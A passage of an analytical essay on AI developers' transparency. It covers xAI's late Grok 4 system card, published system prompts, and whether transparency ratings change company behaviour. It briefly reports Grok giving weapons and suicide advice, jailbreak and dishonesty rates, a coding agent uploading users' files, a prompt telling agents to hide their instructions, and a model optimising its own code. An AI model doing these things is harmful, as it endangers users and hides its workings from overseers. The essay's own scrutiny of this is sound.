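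Researchers at rival companies criticised the missing card. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible", as Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. He said xAI had given no information about dangerous-capability evaluations and that it was unclear whether the company had done any safety training. He also said the chatbot gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". Marks acknowledged that Google and OpenAI also had problems with safety reporting, but said they at least tested their models before release and documented the findings.

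Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it was false to say the company had run no dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. According to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), xAI did not answer questions about whether it had a system card or would publish one.

Barak and Marks both worked for xAI's competitors, which Barak mentioned, but anyone could confirm their main complaint by checking whether xAI had published a system card. The suspicion that xAI had not tested the model at all was harder to judge, and only xAI could have settled it.

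The card, dated 20 August, includes tests of knowledge about biological and chemical weapons, hacking and persuasion, so xAI had run such tests by then. It does not say whether xAI ran them before the July release. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, says that xAI evaluated that model before releasing it.

The delay was serious because the results covered xAI's greatest concern, Grok 4's ability in biology, which the company said significantly exceeded that of human experts, so it had added filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons. For six weeks, customers used the model while the public had neither the scores nor a description of the filters. The published prompts could not have provided this information, because the filters operate outside the prompt.

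### Grok's documentation since then

As companies move safeguards into training, a published prompt becomes a less complete guide to them, because rules that a model learns in training do not have to appear in its prompt. xAI described Grok 4's system prompt as its primary safeguard against deception and political bias, and as an important one against harmful requests. For its next main model, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes training on examples of good responses to both harmless and harmful requests. By April 2026, according to the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI was training its model to reason about the rules on refusals, then using reinforcement learning to reward good responses.

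xAI now says on its safety page, *Trust & Safety*, that it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models. However, the company, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but the model's card is dated 14 July, the day the model entered the European market, according to xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). The six-day gap matters more than it would have in 2025 because of California's new reporting duty, although a company can meet that duty with a separate document.

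The cards have also become more like product literature. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) says its primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, says the same and has 21 pages on coding, office work, engineering, AI research and search, and 11 on safety.

Those 11 pages include some unfavourable results. Grok 4.6 complied with 3.9% of the attacks in a jailbreak set called StrongREJECT, up from 1.5% for Grok 4.5, although compliance on xAI's standard set fell from 0.73% to 0.04%. Measured dishonesty rose from 0.67% to 1.9%. Grok 4 had scored 43% on an earlier version of the dishonesty test, which also counted answers in which the model was obviously playing a role, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall since then reflects a more honest model.

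In the card's section on AI research, xAI reports that an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to make itself run faster. It tried 297 possible improvements and proposed seven changes to the code, three of which xAI now uses. This is useful disclosure on a subject where the AI Safety Index reviewers had found none from xAI. But xAI frames the ability as an achievement and, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, doesn't say what level of ability would call for stronger safeguards.

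On 23 September 2026, SpaceXAI's GitHub page showed that the prompt repository was last updated on 18 November 2025, the day after the date on the Grok 4.1 card. The company had updated several of its other repositories that month. The Future of Life Institute dates the last update to the prompts to December 2025, which makes little difference. xAI has issued cards for at least three newer models since. The repository mainly covers consumer products, and Grok 4.5 and 4.6 were not yet in those products when their cards came out, which may partly explain the lack of updates. Still, it seems more likely that xAI stopped publishing changes to its consumer prompts than that it left them all unchanged for ten months. The Grok 4.6 card says that system prompts steer the model towards honesty and pay special attention to weapons, but it does not print them.

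In July 2026, users discovered that Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, could upload an entire folder from their computer to xAI's cloud storage. One user reported losing control of passwords, documents and photos this way. xAI disabled the feature, promised to delete the data and released all the code, including the system prompts. Willison found remnants of the upload feature in ordinary program files, separate from the prompts, so a user who had seen only the prompts would probably have missed it. He also noticed that the prompt for Grok Build's helper agents, now public on GitHub, includes an instruction not to reveal its contents to the user.

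### What the other companies publish

According to the summer 2026 grading sheets for the AI Safety Index, seven of the nine companies disclosed no system prompts for their deployed models. The table covers the five American companies.

| Company | System prompts | Behaviour specification | System cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For its website and mobile apps, without tool descriptions | Yes | Yes |
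| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Published, but apparently not updated since late 2025 | No | Yes, since August 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | Promised | Yes |

Anthropic first shared a full system prompt in March 2024, when it released Claude 3. Since August 2024 it has published the prompts for its website and apps and promised to log changes. By summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted prompts for 13 models, some in several versions. But the published text leaves out descriptions of the model's tools, such as web search. These descriptions are also instructions that can affect when the model searches or what it does with the results. Willison reported the omission in 2025, and the institute found the same omission in 2026. The published prompts also do not apply to Anthropic's API.

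Anthropic's system cards cover matters that no prompt would show. The *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card*, for example, states that the company still did not train on the model's chain of thought. Some of the text that shapes a model's character also never appears in its prompt. In 2025 an outsider, Richard Weiss, got the same model to reproduce a long document about its values and identity. Anthropic, which had used the document in training, confirmed that it was authentic. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, its behaviour specification for Claude, so readers no longer have to extract this kind of guidance from the model.

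According to the July 2025, November 2025 and summer 2026 sheets, OpenAI had published no system prompts. Its system cards cover much of what a prompt leaves out. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes results on forbidden content, jailbreaks, and hidden instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a behaviour specification of about 28,000 words, and tests of how well its models follow it.

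OpenAI's Model Spec allows system messages to override some of its rules, so readers who know a default rule still cannot tell whether ChatGPT's unpublished system prompt has changed it. Trendshift lists a popular unofficial collection of extracted prompts, including one for GPT-6 Astra, but these may be incomplete or out of date, and readers cannot rely on them without OpenAI's confirmation.

Meta has promised to publish a specification covering matters such as honesty, refusals and whether a model accepts being shut down, and to report how well its models follow it. A developer's prompt matters less for models that anyone can download, since whoever runs the model can write a new one. But companies such as DeepSeek also run their own chatbots, and DeepSeek does not disclose its chatbot's prompt.

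Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to include the system prompt in their reports to the AI Office. European officials may therefore see prompts that OpenAI and Google do not publish.

### How the ratings count each kind of disclosure

Disclosing the system prompt is one of 100 indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. xAI scored 14 in the 2025 edition, so publishing its prompts could have earned it at most one of those points. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that xAI earned no points for basic information about its model, such as the kinds of input it accepts. OpenAI also earned no points for basic model information, although it had published a card for its model.

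In the AI Safety Index, system prompts and behaviour specifications are two of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain. If the reviewers counted all ten equally, each would make up a tenth of that domain and a sixtieth of the overall score. A company that went from an F to an A on system prompts alone would then gain less than 0.07 points. System cards can affect the score much more, through the Risk Assessment domain.

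Neither index therefore lets a company make up for missing safety tests by publishing prompts, and the small weights given to prompts seem about right. A bigger problem is that raters may not notice when a company stops updating its published prompts. The Future of Life Institute defines full transparency as releasing the exact prompts in use, keeping a version history and explaining important choices. In its 2026 sheet, the institute says xAI "regularly releases" its prompts, but lists a last update that was about six months old when it finished collecting evidence.

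### Are published prompts worth having?

Publishing prompts takes little work because the company has already written them. A company can release a changed prompt within minutes, while a thorough system card may require weeks of testing. Publishing prompts is also unusually useful for exposing deliberate interference. In both incidents in early 2025, someone at xAI changed what Grok said about politics, which tests of dangerous capabilities are not designed to catch. The Future of Life Institute says outsiders also need the prompts to verify safety claims and repeat tests.

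Users can partly check a published prompt by asking the chatbot to repeat its instructions, but the answer is unreliable. In July 2025 a user of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4 that spends longer on each question, reported that the model refused to show its prompt. Willison first took this as a sign of secrecy, then added that it might be a display fault and that text resembling the prompt might have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. He concluded that nobody outside the company could be sure.

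The main danger is that people will mistake prompts for fuller disclosure. A prompt is easy to read and seems candid, and a line such as "refuse harmful requests" can sound like evidence that the model does so. In its statement about Grok 4's search for Musk's views, xAI said it had shared the prompt changes "for transparency", at a time when it had published no safety results for the model. The transparency section of the August card consists of one paragraph on training and a link to the prompts. xAI's prompts were public in January 2026, when Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" after tests on its app, its website and X. The organisation, which reviews technology for families, cited serious safety failures, poor age checks and failing content moderation.

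On balance, system prompts are worth publishing alongside a system card, but they are a poor substitute for one. Published prompts would be a much more reliable record if companies published them automatically, as Willison proposed for xAI in July 2025 after the manual process had failed. If the system that deploys a new prompt also copies it to the public repository, employees cannot forget to update the record, and outsiders can see an unauthorised change as soon as it takes effect. This works only if every instruction passes through that system, including tool descriptions and any text the company adds to API requests.

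Companies could also state in each system card which version of the system prompt they used in the tests, and report the main results with and without it. Readers would then know how much the safeguards depend on text that the company can change quickly. If the published prompt later changed, they would know which results might need repeating. An external evaluator with access to the live product could periodically confirm that the published prompt matches the one in use, which users cannot do by questioning the chatbot.

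## Whether ratings change what companies do

A rating has no legal force, so it can change a company only through people who respond to it. Executives may dislike press coverage that ranks their company near the bottom. A hospital choosing between two models may prefer the one whose developer explains how it was tested. Researchers may consider ratings when choosing an employer, and investors when deciding where to invest. Lawmakers can turn an indicator into a legal duty, which also binds companies that ignored the rating.

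To show that a rating had an effect, a study would ideally find a change that came after the rating, concerned the items it covers, and was larger than the change at similar companies that nobody rated:

effect = (change at rated companies) − (change at unrated companies)

Suppose rated companies disclose ten more items than a year earlier, and similar unrated companies disclose eight more. The best estimate of the rating's effect is two items, because the rated companies would probably have disclosed the other eight anyway.

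Whether ratings change what companies do is hard to measure for frontier AI developers because the raters cover nearly all of them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI appear in both main indexes, so there is no good unrated group to compare them with. The next best approach is to follow the same companies from one edition to the next and consider what else could explain each change.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023

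The index's average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025. Changes in method explain much of both the rise and the fall, so the scores alone are weak evidence that the index worked for half a year and then stopped.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used the same 100 indicators as the 2023 edition but a different way of gathering evidence. In 2023 the team searched for public information on ten companies. In 2024 it asked 19 companies for reports, which could include unpublished information, and 14 submitted them. These companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. If all of that information earned points, the average score would have been about 41 without it, only four points higher than in 2023.

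Most of the rise therefore probably came from the team asking companies for information. This is still one of the clearest effects that either index has had, because the requests made the information public. Wan and colleagues add that companies developed internal processes for answering. But the rise doesn't show that companies became more open in their own documents. Some of the new information also took little effort to provide. For example, several companies clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data. Others gave more substantial answers, such as their first figures for the computing power used in training.

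In 2025 the team also changed the questions. Of the 100 indicators, nine stayed the same, 36 were altered versions of old ones, and 55 were new. Seven companies wrote reports, half as many as in 2024, and all seven had done so before. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

The set of companies also changed. The nine companies in both editions scored about six points lower on average, which accounts for roughly a third of the fall in the overall average. The rest came from companies entering and leaving. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) all finished in the bottom half. They averaged 21.5, while the five companies that left had averaged just over 60 the year before.

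Six companies have appeared in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −23 |

AI21 Labs and Amazon, the two lowest scorers in 2023, rose the most, while the two highest scorers fell the most. Low scores may have embarrassed the two companies into disclosing more, but the same pattern could appear without any pressure from the index. An extreme score often partly reflects temporary circumstances, such as one badly documented model, so the next score tends to be closer to the average, an effect known as regression to the mean. The new method also helped AI21 Labs greatly, since roughly half of its points in 2024 came from information it had not published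 before.

### Disclosures that companies withdrew

Wan and colleagues give several examples of companies that stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. These are a firmer sign of decline because they do not depend on the average or on which companies took part.

| Company | What it disclosed in 2024 | What it disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | The size of its training data, 1.2 trillion tokens | Nothing |
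| AI21 Labs | Computing power, energy use and carbon emissions for training | None of these figures |
| OpenAI | Its supplier of computing power, Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
| OpenAI | How it detects misuse, warns users and bans them | Much less, mainly that the model can refuse some image requests |
| Meta | The number and type of chips it used, 16,000 Nvidia A100s | The type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number |

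The two columns concern different models. The companies declined to give the same facts about newer models, but did not retract what they had disclosed about older ones. Wan and colleagues chose these cases as examples and did not count every such case, so the table shows that companies became less open on some items but not how common this was.

AI21 Labs gave its energy figures in one edition and dropped them in the next, though its total score was still among the highest. This suggests that answers obtained through a questionnaire may not last. Meta's withdrawals are part of a broader change. According to Stanford HAI, it published no technical report for Llama 4, and its score fell by 29 points in a year.

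Wan and colleagues attribute such withdrawals to AI's transition from a research field to a commercial market. That seems plausible. Meta and OpenAI disclosed less even though they had ranked first and second among these six companies in 2023 and risked losing those positions.

At least one example points in the other direction. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the White House they would protect their models from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies described their security measures, and the team says some disclosed them because of the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the shares are not directly comparable. But the team received the new answers directly, which makes its claim more credible than one based on a change in the average.

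### The AI Safety Index since 2025

The AI Safety Index has a shorter record, but its overall scores are easy to compare because they all use the same scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
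| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

The seven companies graded in all three editions averaged 1.40, then 1.64, then 1.47. Their average was only 0.07 higher after a year of grades and detailed advice.

Individual score changes are hard to interpret because the reviewers and indicators also changed. The panel went from six people to eight and then seven, while the number of indicators rose from 33 to 35 and then 37. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled within five months and then fell by more than half, though the company published no safety framework at any point. The reviewers probably caused part of the rise. The Future of Life Institute reports in the winter 2025 edition that they gave Chinese companies credit for practices that Chinese law requires. If a score can swing this much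 with so little change in published policy, a change of 0.2 is weak evidence of anything, yet in 2026 the institute marked OpenAI's grade as down because its score fell by 0.03.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Its score of 1.32 would have put it fourth even if the scores of xAI and Z.ai had not fallen. In the winter edition, the institute had advised Meta to answer its survey, make its model card more substantive, join international reporting efforts and sign the EU's code of practice. Meta then answered the survey and published more about its tests, but did not sign the code. Its largest gain was in Information Sharing, where its grade rose from D- to D+.

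Meta may have been responding to the rating, but there are other possible explanations. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers noticed a change in Meta's attitude to risk after it reshuffled its leadership. Legal deadlines in California and Europe were also approaching. The improvement was mostly in documents and procedures. Meta's grade fell from a D+ to a D- in Current Harms, the domain that relies most on outside tests and real incidents. This does not prove that Meta's products became more harmful, because the institute had added indicators on incidents and military work to that domain.

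### Who answers the survey

The institute presents participation in its survey as a success in itself. Three of seven companies answered in summer 2025, five of eight that winter and five of nine in summer 2026. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies and that the higher turnout "shows that they care". He gave no example of a decision that had changed.

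*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release for the winter edition, called the turnout "a win for transparency" and said that five leading companies had taken part for the first time. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new, because OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had already answered in the summer, though the wording could suggest that all five were new.

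Survey participation is partly circular as evidence that ratings change what companies do, because answering the survey is one of the index's own indicators. The institute listed participation as a sign of progress for both companies that newly took part. A better measure is what the public learned from the answers. For example, Google DeepMind's answers about its unpublished whistleblowing policy gave reviewers and readers information to assess.

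xAI did not answer in 2026, for the first time since the index began. Its grade for Information Sharing fell from a C to a D, though the missing survey can explain only a small part of this. Perhaps a company that answers the questions and still gets a D concludes that answering is not worth the effort. xAI has not given this as its reason, but raters who depend on voluntary answers have to consider the possibility. If harsh grades drive companies away, the index becomes less informative about the companies that most need scrutiny.

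### The weakened promises to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four highest-scoring companies in the 2026 index, have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. This was the most important change in these years, and it went against the raters' advice.

Anthropic used to promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate, but now says only that it would consider pausing, depending partly on its competitors. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to its competitors' actions. The Future of Life Institute says that Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the commitment in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta has also retreated. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop together on terms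 that everyone can verify.

The grades did little to discourage this. Anthropic got a C for its safety framework in summer 2025, a C+ that winter and a B- in summer 2026, after it had weakened its promise. The reviewers criticised the weaker promise but valued the new framework's detail and its provisions for outside review. Outsiders cannot check without the individual grades whether the reviewers might have given an even higher grade if Anthropic had kept the promise, but the company still saw its grade rise after dropping a demanding commitment.

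The companies might have abandoned these promises sooner without the ratings, and there is no unrated group to compare them with. But a company that pauses could lose its lead over its rivals and a great deal of revenue, and a slightly better grade is a small reward by comparison. A company gives up far less by publishing an existing policy, so ratings are more likely to affect that kind of decision.

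### Other explanations for the improvements

OpenAI's whistleblowing policy shows that a rating can reward a change it did not cause, in this case one for which the press deserves most of the credit. In summer 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index that had published its policy, and the institute cited this among the reasons for OpenAI's second place. But the institute also says that OpenAI published the policy only after the media had revealed its restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which stop people from criticising the company. Vox reported on the clauses in May 2024, seven months before the first index appeared.

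The index may still have helped the practice spread. In summer 2025 the institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their whistleblowing policies and match OpenAI's standard. By November Anthropic had shared more details in the survey and promised a public version, which it had published by June 2026. The timing and the specific advice make this one of the better cases for an effect. But California's SB 53, which also protects employees who report serious risks, took effect in the same period and may explain the change. The other three companies did not publish a full policy, so the advice can have led at most one of the four to publish.

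Law is also the main alternative explanation for the longer safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated theirs as American and European deadlines approached. In summer 2025, the institute urged DeepSeek and Zhipu AI to publish frameworks, but neither had done so a year later. SB 53 gave the American companies more reason to act. This comparison is rough, since several of them had frameworks before the law existed, but it suggests that the institute's advice alone was not enough.

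Wan and colleagues point to AI21 Labs, Writer and especially IBM as evidence that the Foundation Model Transparency Index can improve companies' behaviour. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 in a year, and Writer's from 56 to 72. But all three companies sell mainly to businesses, which may want this information regardless of the index. IBM advertises "enterprise-grade trust" and contrasts its models with others trained on pirated data. The index's new points for explaining who holds missing information probably also raised these companies' scores.

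A company that wants to reassure buyers gains more from disclosure if an independent team publishes scores that buyers can compare. To show that this happens, researchers would need evidence that buyers used the scores, for example in tenders or in their stated reasons for choosing a model, and not just a high score at a company that sells to businesses.

Criticism of a specific failure can also change what a company does faster than an index can. After researchers at rival companies complained that Grok 4 had no card, xAI published one within six weeks. The next Foundation Model Transparency Index came out in December and scored an older model.

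### Whether ratings shape laws

An index could have more effect by influencing a law than by embarrassing companies, because the law would also apply to companies that do not care about their score. Wan and colleagues say that policymakers incorporated the 2023 edition into the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and into the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress. The bill is the more obvious case because it appeared two months after the index and covers similar subjects, but that Congress ended without passing it.

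The index's influence on the EU AI Act is harder to judge. The Act requires a public summary of training content, which is close to the disclosures the index scores. But the European Parliament voted for a public summary of copyrighted training material in June 2023, four months before the index's first edition. The index therefore did not originate this requirement, though it may have affected other details of the Act.

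Some of the ratings' influence probably comes from the people who produce them. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, was one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's code of practice, and his expertise may have mattered more than any company's score. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns, so the effect of its index is similarly difficult to separate from that of its lobbying.

The law now influences the index as well. Wan and colleagues aligned their 2025 indicators with the EU's template for training-data summaries, and they expect scores to rise from 2026 because of the legal duty. They also think the code influenced Google, which added harmful manipulation to its safety framework after the code listed it as a risk. If training-data scores rise in the next edition, the law will be the most likely cause, so the rise will not show that companies respond to ratings. The index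 will still help show whether companies comply with the law.

### What studies of other ratings found

The evidence is better in fields where researchers could compare companies or places. Of these, face analysis is the closest to AI safety. In the *Gender Shades* audit, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) showed that systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' systems on the same photographs in August 2018, and also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

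| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and their largest improvements were for the group that the audit highlighted. This is stronger evidence than either AI index offers, because Raji and Buolamwini measured the products themselves and used the same test twice. The main gap is that nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved too, from an even worse start. The study also covered only five companies, and the named ones knew what kind of test to expect, so they may have improved more on these photographs than in ordinary use.

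Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, studied several hundred American companies with environmental ratings from KLD, an agency that advised socially responsible investors. They made use of KLD's extension of its ratings to more companies, because the newly rated companies had not chosen to take part. They tracked the toxic emissions that companies reported to the government. Companies with poor ratings later improved more than the others, especially if they were in highly regulated industries or had cheap ways to improve.

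The study's design is much better than a comparison of two editions of an index, but it has limits. Companies with bad records have more room to improve, so regression to the mean may explain part of the result. The companies also reported their own emissions. And investors who wanted to avoid polluters could use KLD's ratings directly, whereas it is not clear that anyone uses transparency scores to decide whether to fund an AI developer.

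*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003), the best-known study of public grades, examines the hygiene grades that Los Angeles County began issuing in 1998 for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. Inspectors might have become more generous once a letter grade depended on their scores, so Jin and Leslie also compared hospital records in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California. They estimated that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%.

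That estimate has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with better data and found that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. Daniel Ho now sits on the advisory board of the Foundation Model Transparency Index and can warn its team about this kind of mistake.

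Some of the conditions in these studies hold for AI developers. Regulation is growing, and some improvements are easy to make, such as publishing a policy or the number of runs in a test. If Chatterji and Toffel's results carry over, poorly rated companies should be the most likely to make these improvements. xAI is a counterexample so far, at least in the AI Safety Index.

The other conditions mostly do not hold for AI. Chatbots do not display a grade to users the way restaurants do at the door. Restaurant inspectors can enter the kitchen, but AI raters rely heavily on the companies' own documents. *Gender Shades* produced one clear number for a fault that the companies could fix. A D for existential safety does not identify a single defect of this kind, and the reviewers themselves disagree about what a good solution would be. The closest AI equivalent is an outside test of a released model,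 such as Gray Swan's tracker. Repeating the same tests over several releases could eventually provide equally good evidence about the behaviour they cover.

### Disclosure chosen to earn points

Companies that respond to a rating may choose the changes that earn the most points for the least effort. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed ways for companies to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". This advice is sensible if the easy steps are valuable, as publishing a whistleblowing policy is. But a company that takes only the easy steps can improve its grade without addressing its most serious risks.

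Companies that earn an easy point for transparency about computing power may disclose little else about it. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, all six established technology companies disclosed that they used their own machines, while only three of the seven start-ups named their supplier. But on the other computing indicators, the established companies earned an average of 18.8% of the points, slightly less than the start-ups' 21.4%.

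Companies also learn how to write answers that score well. Wan and colleagues say that the 2025 reports addressed the specific elements needed for a point more directly than before, and that answers became more similar across companies. They attribute the similarity to the sample answers they had provided. This is fine if the answers are true and useful, since a standard format makes companies easier to compare and a company that copies the format still has to supply the facts.

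Companies have also become more explicit about what they don't disclose. In earlier years they often left such answers blank, but Amazon acknowledged on 33 indicators that it did not disclose the information, and Google did so on 30. Google sometimes gave reasons, such as the risk that attackers could plant harmful material in its training data or the lack of a standard way to measure environmental effects. Readers can now dispute these reasons, though the underlying facts remain private.

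Gaming the index becomes harmful when a company earns a point without giving the information, or when it neglects matters the index does not cover. The first problem is visible in the published answers, but the second is harder to detect because nobody scores those matters. For example, a company could raise its score by moving staff from writing a thorough system card to filling in a questionnaire.

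Raters could check whether companies are working for the score by including a few items they had not announced in advance. Companies that improved on the announced items but not on similar unannounced ones would probably be doing so. The unannounced items could also serve as a comparison, since there are too few unrated companies to provide one. Changing the indicators every year makes prepared answers less useful, but it also makes trends almost impossible to read, as happened with the 2025 edition, which left only nine of 100 indicators unchanged. An index could keep perhaps half of its indicators fixed and replace the others each year.
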